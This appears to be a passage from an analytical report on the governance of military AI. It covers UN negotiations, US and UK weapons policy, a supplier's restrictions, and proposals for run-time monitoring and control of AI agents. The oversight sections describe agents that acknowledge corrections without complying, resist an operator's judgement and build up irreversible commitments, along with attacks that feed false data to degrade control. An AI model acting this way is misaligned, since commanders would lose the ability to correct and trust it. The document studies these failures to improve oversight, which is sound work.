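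Published counts of support measure different things. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad political support for controls on AI weapons. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the states that accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations. A large majority therefore supports some kind of control, but under the consensus rule it could not secure a mandate for a treaty.

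Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. In August, it had asked states to keep the elements already in the text and add a ban on weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026). The new group can still take up that request, but until it finishes, commanders will have to rely on existing law and their own governments' policies.

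### American and British policy

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Together, these terms come close to requiring predictability, though the directive does not use the word. It sets no maximum duration, so a commander who intends a three-day search could comply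 with a three-day limit.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive requires new verification and testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests. As with the UN draft, it is unclear whether a growing memory would count as a change.

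The directive covers weapons, and a planning agent is not an autonomous weapon under it if a person approves the agent's output. Agent Network would therefore not need the senior review for autonomous weapons as long as people select and strike the targets, as the Department of War says they do.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement from the UK Ministry of Defence, requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement suited to the context. The ministry accepts that this could be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons. The United States is not a party but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

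Neither policy rules out a weapon that acts without live supervision. Both leave the people in charge of each programme to decide what is "appropriate" or suited to the context. This allows for the differences between a naval gun and a drone swarm, but it gives outsiders little to check.

### Restrictions set by a supplier

A company that supplies an AI model can impose its own limits. Anthropic's terms did not allow the Department of War to use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. He argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

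President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not whether the models were fit for weapons.

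OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, a looser standard than human control, so the restriction may exclude few weapons that the directive would allow. The restriction would also weaken if the department relaxed its policy.

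A supplier can know things about a model's reliability that a navy does not, and its refusal can delay a use that testing has not yet justified. But its restrictions last only as long as the contract, and the customer can turn to another company. A supplier is also poorly placed to judge proportionality or the duration of an attack, because it does not know the commander's plans.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

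Campaigners and the ICRC use "meaningful human control" for the standard they want the law to protect. The UN draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the American directive refers to appropriate levels of judgement. The wording reflects a disagreement about whether someone must be able to intervene while a weapon operates or control beforehand can be enough.

The philosopher Nathan Wood, lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, argues that weapons without live supervision can be permissible. His argument is most persuasive when people decide everything that matters before launch. A crew that sends a weapon for ten minutes into an area containing only enemy warships has chosen the targets, the place and the time. A radio link would add little to that control and could reveal the crew's position to the enemy. Live supervision does not guarantee control either. The crew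 that shot down the Tornado was supervising its weapon live and still accepted the computer's error.

The rule on precautions is the best reply to Wood's conclusion. Forces must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but without supervision this may not become apparent to anyone until after the attack. The same rule requires commanders to choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm. If a supervised weapon would do the job and its communications link would probably hold, commanders need to justify choosing an unsupervised one. Wood's conclusion is therefore easiest to accept when the situation has little time to change. The case is much weaker for a weapon that searches for three days, because there is far more time for new information to emerge that would justify cancelling the attack.

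The lawyers Daniele Amoroso and Diego Mauri and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would extend the standard to decision-support systems, which do not themselves fire weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini had earlier identified three purposes of human control over weapons. It should let a person prevent a malfunction from causing unlawful harm, keep a person accountable for the result, and ensure that a person makes the moral decision to use force.

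Lavender shows why these purposes can matter even when software only recommends. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is unlikely to catch a mistaken identification, but is formally accountable for a judgement that comes largely from the software. A rule that covers only weapons would still treat this as a human decision.

The main objection to the extension is that it could cover almost everything a headquarters uses. Weather forecasts, maps and fuel reports all influence attacks, and a commander cannot investigate each of them. One way to limit it would be to consider how much the approver depends on the system. A commander who reads a weather forecast still chooses the target, but an officer who sees only the options an agent has selected, with no time to look at the underlying intelligence, has little basis for choosing anything else.

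That test would apply the standard to the naval agent when a weapons crew relies on the agent's picture and has no other source. The officers would then need to know which labels the agent had inferred and have time to check them before the crew fired. If an officer lacked both the knowledge and the time, their approval would satisfy a rule that requires only that a human make the final decision, but not meaningful human control as Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini would apply it.

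## Proposed oversight during operation

A commander who relies on an agent during an operation needs some sign of whether its supervisors still have control. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring human control continuously and letting an agent do less as the measurement falls. Sahoo objects that writers on military AI usually treat control as something a system either has or lacks. Aircraft engineers have already flown a more limited method, in which a simple controller takes over when a complex one goes too far. Other proposals concern which people and institutions should step in.

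### Six failures and how to measure them

Sahoo derives six kinds of control failure from abilities that older automation lacked. For example, an agent that takes orders in everyday language can misinterpret them, unlike a drone that flies between fixed waypoints. Each failure has its own measurement and countermeasure.

- **Misinterpreted orders.** An officer tells an agent to "keep an eye on the crossing", and the agent follows every vehicle that leaves it. An enemy who plants false reports can distort the interpretation further. Before deployment, officers write down exactly what typical orders mean, and testers compare this with what the agent does in normal and manipulated conditions. The interpretation score is 1 minus the average difference in meaning, which runs from 0 to 1.
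- **Absorbed corrections.** An officer orders a drone to stop watching a convoy. The drone acknowledges the order, changes its route and keeps its camera on the convoy. The correction ratio divides the actual change in behaviour by the change the officer intended. Sahoo would certify an agent only if the ratio reached 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.
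- **Resistance to an operator's judgement.** An agent with days of evidence that a vessel is hostile goes on treating it as hostile after an officer identifies it as a ferry. The belief gap is the largest difference between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any monitored question, so 90% against 20% gives a gap of 0.7. The agent has to point out such disagreements, show its sources and defer if the operator overrides it, unless that would break a built-in safety limit.
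- **Accumulated commitments.** A logistics agent makes dozens of small, authorised moves that together leave a brigade unable to withdraw. Every action has an irreversibility score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting a weapons release. The commander sets a budget for the total, and an agent that has spent it must stop and ask for new authority.
- **An outdated view of the agent.** An officer orders an agent to hold its last aircraft in reserve, unaware that it sent the aircraft north an hour ago. The measure is the time since the operator last confirmed a summary of the agent's beliefs, plans and commitments. If the operator misses a confirmation, the agent may take only reversible actions.
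- **Cascades in a group.** One drone with corrupted data behaves strangely. Its neighbours react defensively and become harder to correct, which makes them look strange too. The measure is the share of agents that responded correctly to the latest test order and are following their last confirmed orders. Agents must report a strange neighbour to an operator instead of reacting by themselves, and operators can cut unresponsive agents out of the group.

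Sahoo calls these test orders control probes. They are small and harmless, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and an agent should be unable to tell them from routine commands. They give early warning only if agents ignore small corrections before large ones. Sahoo offers no evidence that failures happen in that order. The opposite is plausible, because turning a sensor hardly affects an agent's plan, whereas dropping a suspected missile craft contradicts what the agent has in memory.

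### The lowest of six numbers

Sahoo converts each measurement to a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six results:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

| Measure | Conversion | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| n₁: interpretation | The interpretation score itself | 0.7 |
| n₂: correction | Correction ratio ÷ target ratio, up to 1 | 0.6 |
| n₃: beliefs | 1 − belief gap ÷ largest tolerable gap | 0.6 |
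| n₄: irreversibility | 1 − amount spent ÷ budget | 0.3 |
| n₅: summaries | 1 − time since the last one ÷ longest tolerable time | 0.5 |
| n₆: group | Share of responsive and consistent agents | 0.7 |

The score determines which of five levels of autonomy the agent has. Software outside the agent enforces that level, so that the agent cannot reason its way around a restriction.

| Score | Level | What the agent may do |
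|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent summaries and test orders |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Hold position and protect itself; anything else needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a preset routine, such as returning to base |

Using the minimum prevents good scores from hiding a bad one. An agent that scores 1.0 on five measures and 0.1 on corrections would average 0.85 and stay at the normal level, but its minimum of 0.1 puts it in the safe state.

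Taking the minimum also has side effects that Sahoo does not discuss. Once an agent has spent 40% of its irreversibility budget, n₄ is down to 0.6, and any further spending restricts it to reversible actions. An agent with a budget of 5.0 can therefore spend little more than 2.0 before it is restricted, long before the alert at 0.3. An agent that reports every 15 minutes would drop out of the normal level before each report unless the longest tolerable time were more than 75 minutes. The cap on n₂ hides overreaction, because an agent that moves three aircraft when told to move one has a correction ratio of 3, which is scored as a perfect 1.

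### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and the drones report every 15 minutes.

| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
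| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data, and the belief gap grows. The commander asks for more frequent reports and sends the three drones a test order. At minute 28 the commander orders every drone to ignore the target. Two of the three obey. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone rebuilds them from trusted sources. By minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

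The arithmetic is slightly inconsistent because the target correction ratio changes. A ratio of 0.92 enters the score as 0.92 at the start, and 0.88 enters as 0.88 at minute 33, so the target is 1.0 both times. At minute 28, however, a ratio of 0.4 enters as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a fixed target of 1.0, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the edge of the minimal level, where the software starts to take away an agent's tools. With a fixed target of 0.6, it would have stayed at 0.58, because the belief measure was lower than the correction measure. A caption in the paper describes the correction measure at minute 28 as below its alert level of 0.6, which is true of 0.40 but not of 0.67.

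The return to normal is harder to explain. By minute 33 the drones have used 29% of the budget, so their irreversibility measure, n₄, is 0.71. The final score requires it to be at least 0.86. Spending only accumulates, so n₄ cannot rise that far unless the commander more than doubles the budget or restarts the count. Sahoo's framework lets commanders replenish a budget, but nobody does so in the scenario. Without that step, the drones would have ended the mission under elevated monitoring.

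A smaller error is that the group measure stays at 1.0 while one drone in eight disobeys. By Sahoo's definition it should fall to 0.875, though correcting it would not change any of the scores.

Sahoo also argues that the minimum captured the combined effect of two failures, because the drone with the most false evidence was the one that resisted correction. But the minimum depends only on the worst measure, so the score at minute 28 would still have been 0.58 if n₂ had been a perfect 1.

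These slips could be fixed, but nobody has tested the thresholds, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating. It is also not obvious how to measure some of them in the field. The interpretation score depends on meanings that officers write down before deployment, yet in the scenario the score changes during the mission. Officers issuing orders under fire are unlikely to document what each order means.

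### Busy officers and deliberate interference

In Sahoo's scenario the commander is right about the target, but the belief gap measures disagreement, so it grows just as much when the agent has the better information. Aboard *Vincennes*, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's system had it right. An agent that pointed out the disagreement and showed its evidence might have helped them, whereas a belief reset would have discarded the correct altitude. Sahoo gives operators final authority unless a higher authority detects that they are compromised, but aboard *Vincennes* there were less than four minutes for any such check.

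The framework also takes up a lot of the operator's time. Eight drones that report every 15 minutes produce 32 summaries an hour. If the commander spends a minute confirming each one, that takes 32 minutes of every hour. Doubling the frequency when the score falls would require 64 minutes an hour, and each missed confirmation would restrict another drone. Operators therefore have the most work when control is already weakening, although experiments suggest that supervisors' attention is limited even on quiet days. Sahoo recognises the problem and suggests that AI might handle routine monitoring, but officers would then have to supervise that AI as well.

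An enemy could also lower the score on purpose, an attack that Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". False data could keep drones restricted, and a false warning about a sensor could persuade a commander to erase reliable information. In the river scenario, all eight drones lose the ability to take irreversible actions for about five minutes, even though the enemy damages nothing. Surveillance drones can still watch during that time, but armed drones would be unable to fire while the enemy still could.

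Sahoo proposes varying the thresholds at random within approved limits, keeping them secret and including such attacks in testing. Random thresholds would make the effect harder for an enemy to time, but would also make it harder for the commander to know what the drones may do at a given score.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance keeps a system within a few exact limits and does not otherwise constrain it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to a backup controller when the complex one is about to break a limit. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify, so they do not need to prove that the complex controller is safe or repeat the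 verification each time somebody changes that controller.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a vehicle at distance d from a limit, with a maximum braking rate a, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2ad)

A patrol boat that can slow by half a metre per second every second can travel at up to 20 metres per second when 400 metres from a boundary and still stop before it, but at only 10 when 100 metres away. These limits leave no allowance for a late measurement, so a real monitor needs an extra margin.

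In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew what was wrong but could only radio him to recover, and the unconscious pilot could not respond. As the instructor made his third call, the automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

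The designers of that system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore aimed for it to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted.

The US Air Force has applied the same principle to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that AI first flew in late 2022. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board.

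*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's account, reports that in 2023 the AI flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety trips, which date from the 1990s, stayed the same, so the developers could rewrite the AI without rebuilding the protection around it.

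Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips disconnected the AI. DARPA (2023) also reported some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

Later flights on the same aircraft tested a gentler takeover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends two sets of commands:

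command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin, which is zero at the limit, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. With β = 2, the backup has 2% of the control at a margin of 2, 37% at a margin of 0.5 and all of it at the limit. The backup manoeuvre was a level half-turn, which maintains the aircraft's height and keeps it away from a forbidden area.

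In September 2024 a pilot tried to break limits on height, g-force and area in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed above its minimum height and inside its area, but it briefly exceeded the g-limit by a fraction of a g because the system's model of the controls was too simple. It also bounced near the height limits as control switched repeatedly between the pilot and the backup. Singletary and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft.

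A human pilot flew those tests, so they do not show how the system would handle an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related system kept a neural-network pilot within its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Real flights also have safeguards beyond the automatic backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation flight, also relied on safety pilots and preplanned scenarios.

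War would remove some of that protection. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work does not cover real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air combat. The flights are good evidence that engineers can keep an AI within physical limits on a test range.

### Limits on a plan

A monitor that checks the naval agent's labels may make the same mistake as the agent, because it has to work from much the same sensor reports. No instrument can identify a military target in the way that an altimeter can measure an aircraft's height independently of the AI flying it.

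A plan can also fail even when every step is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) showed this with simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers introduced faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each type of monitor 108 times.

| Monitor | Fault detection rate | Missions completed |
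|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Driving safety only (three versions) | 0% | 40 to 48% |
| Mission rules, checked in the present | 41% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 59% | 73% |

The driving-safety monitors detected nothing because a car can skip a checkpoint without crashing. The monitor that checked whether the car was currently following the mission rules detected faults, but often too late to save the mission, so the completion rate did not improve. Similarly, a supervisor who learns that the naval agent has left a convoy uncovered has found out too late if no aircraft can still reach the convoy.

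Even the best monitor in the experiment had advantages a navy's monitor would lack. Tsai and Hariri reduced the mission to checkpoints, areas and fuel, and they introduced only the kinds of fault their monitor checked for.

Integration also complicates the simple-backup design, which engineers developed for single controllers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) calls extending it to systems with many components "non-trivial", and proposes giving each component a contract under which it guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others behave as it assumes. The naval agent might guarantee that the southern sector is covered, assuming that a frigate stays there. If a logistics agent can send the frigate to refuel, somebody has to find that dependence and write it into both contracts.

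A cap on duration, area or number of engagements, such as the ICRC and the UN draft propose, requires no judgement about targets, so it limits the harm from a targeting error even if no monitor recognises the error. Sahoo's irreversibility budget extends the idea to plans by adding up a fixed score for each type of action. Fixed scores are questionable because circumstances can change how reversible an action is. For example, sending an aircraft north is easy to undo if a second aircraft is nearby, but not once a missile has come through the gap the first one left. With a budget of 5.0, an armed agent could also transmit three weapons releases before the score restricted it, even if the first had been a mistake.

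### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A backup controller needs a safe state to bring the system to. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a car or helicopter can come to rest, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its safe state might be circling in clear airspace. A spacecraft might use a safe orbit. A safe state can be temporary, since a circling aeroplane still burns fuel.

Transferring control between a person and a machine is unsafe at some moments. The F-16's ground-collision system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, because a sudden climb could itself cause an accident. Similarly, shutting down an automatic gun during a missile attack may protect the crew from the gun's errors but leave them exposed to the missiles.

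Sahoo's examples of a safe state are returning to base, holding position and powering down. A drone that powers down in the air will crash, one that holds position under fire may be shot down, and one that flies home may cross airspace where friendly crews do not expect it. Each option could be right in some circumstances, so the commander has to choose one before the mission and revise the choice as the situation changes.

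The naval agent has no obvious fallback equivalent to circling. If it stops updating its picture, a ship moving at 30 knots will be 15 nautical miles from its last marked position after half an hour. A better fallback might be to keep passing on raw sensor reports but stop inferring identities and redirecting aircraft. Officers would lose much of the agent's help but still have current data, and they would have to practise working that way.

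Oversight also needs rules for returning control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that hand control back as soon as the danger clears from those that wait for a separate condition. The ground-collision system waits until the aircraft is on a clear course. If an agent regained its tools as soon as its score passed a threshold, it could lose them again a minute later, and the officers taking over from it would have to keep starting and stopping.

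### Who should step in

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments decide which systems need extra oversight based on how they behave rather than on labels such as "human in the loop". A system would need extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as drift or failure in unfamiliar surroundings, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

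This closes a gap left by rules that cover only weapons. The naval agent would qualify if a weapons crew relied on its picture. The proposal lists Maven and Lavender among existing systems of concern. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would not qualify because its software followed fixed rules, even though it failed because it had been running for so long.

AI researchers would help set performance thresholds, design tests under changed conditions and define how systems can fail after deployment. A voluntary international forum would update the standards, and each government would test its own systems with its own staff. This protects secrets but prevents outsiders from confirming the results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose banning AI systems from controlling nuclear launches and from giving orders to soldiers. The second ban might affect the naval agent, depending on whether a request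 for a radar sweep counts as an order to the aircraft's crew.

These criteria determine which systems receive scrutiny, but they do not detect when one is going wrong. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, divide oversight among people at three levels. Designers build in the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors can override or halt the system during operation. The paper also proposes that every anomaly produce a signal early enough for a person to respond before the anomaly has consequences, and that intervention be "functionally immediate".

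The proposal allows for some delay from human judgement on the grounds that it leads to better decisions about civilian harm, but does not specify how much delay is acceptable. Specifying this matters more as agents delegate to one another because delegation, as Richard and colleagues point out, shortens the time between a failure and its effect on the commander's picture of the situation.

In April 2026 Annett and Giordano added five levels of autonomy, with mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses defined escalation thresholds, and logs that investigators can audit. At the lowest level, a person makes each decision with the machine's advice. At the highest, people exercise authority through design, testing and doctrine rather than at the moment of action. The highest level is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version, which required people to be able to intervene at every level.

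*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, argues for more control in advance. A person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, it argues, because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The article therefore proposes building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights.

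One proposal describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the low frequencies and strengthens or weakens the high ones according to the circumstances.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because the speed of a change is not a reliable guide to whether it is sound. Drift over several weeks is a low-frequency change, which the weighting would preserve. A sudden ceasefire requires an abrupt change, which the weighting might weaken unless somebody had planned for it. The article also does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision. Building in priorities can also have unwanted effects. In a simulated crisis, a list of presidential priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire.

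| Proposal | Who acts | On what signal | How fast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Commander, with software that enforces restrictions | The lowest of six measures | Five minutes from false data to correction in the scenario | One invented scenario |
| Run-time assurance | Backup controller | A physical limit about to be broken | Seconds or less | Flights, including a rescue |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Governments, with AI researchers | Two criteria for the type of system | No timetable | Argument from known failures |
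| Annett and Giordano | Designers, commanders and field supervisors | Anomalies and escalation thresholds | "Functionally immediate", with no figure | No trial |
| Breaking Defense | Commanders and designers, beforehand | Weights that respond to circumstances | Continuous once built in | No trial |

Slow drift is a hard case for all of them. One example is the naval agent that stopped querying a slow allied radar and so never discovered that the radar had been repaired. The agent still obeys test orders, uses little of its irreversibility budget and crosses no escalation threshold. Its belief gap stays small unless an officer has stated a view about the radar. A run-time monitor would intervene only if somebody had already written a rule requiring the agent to query every radar at least once a day.

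Sahoo's regular summaries are the most likely to reveal the problem, because they list what has changed since the previous summary. But the change would appear only once, perhaps as one line among dozens, and an officer who had confirmed that summary would have no reason to return to it. An expiry date on the agent's test evidence would at least force a fresh check, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.
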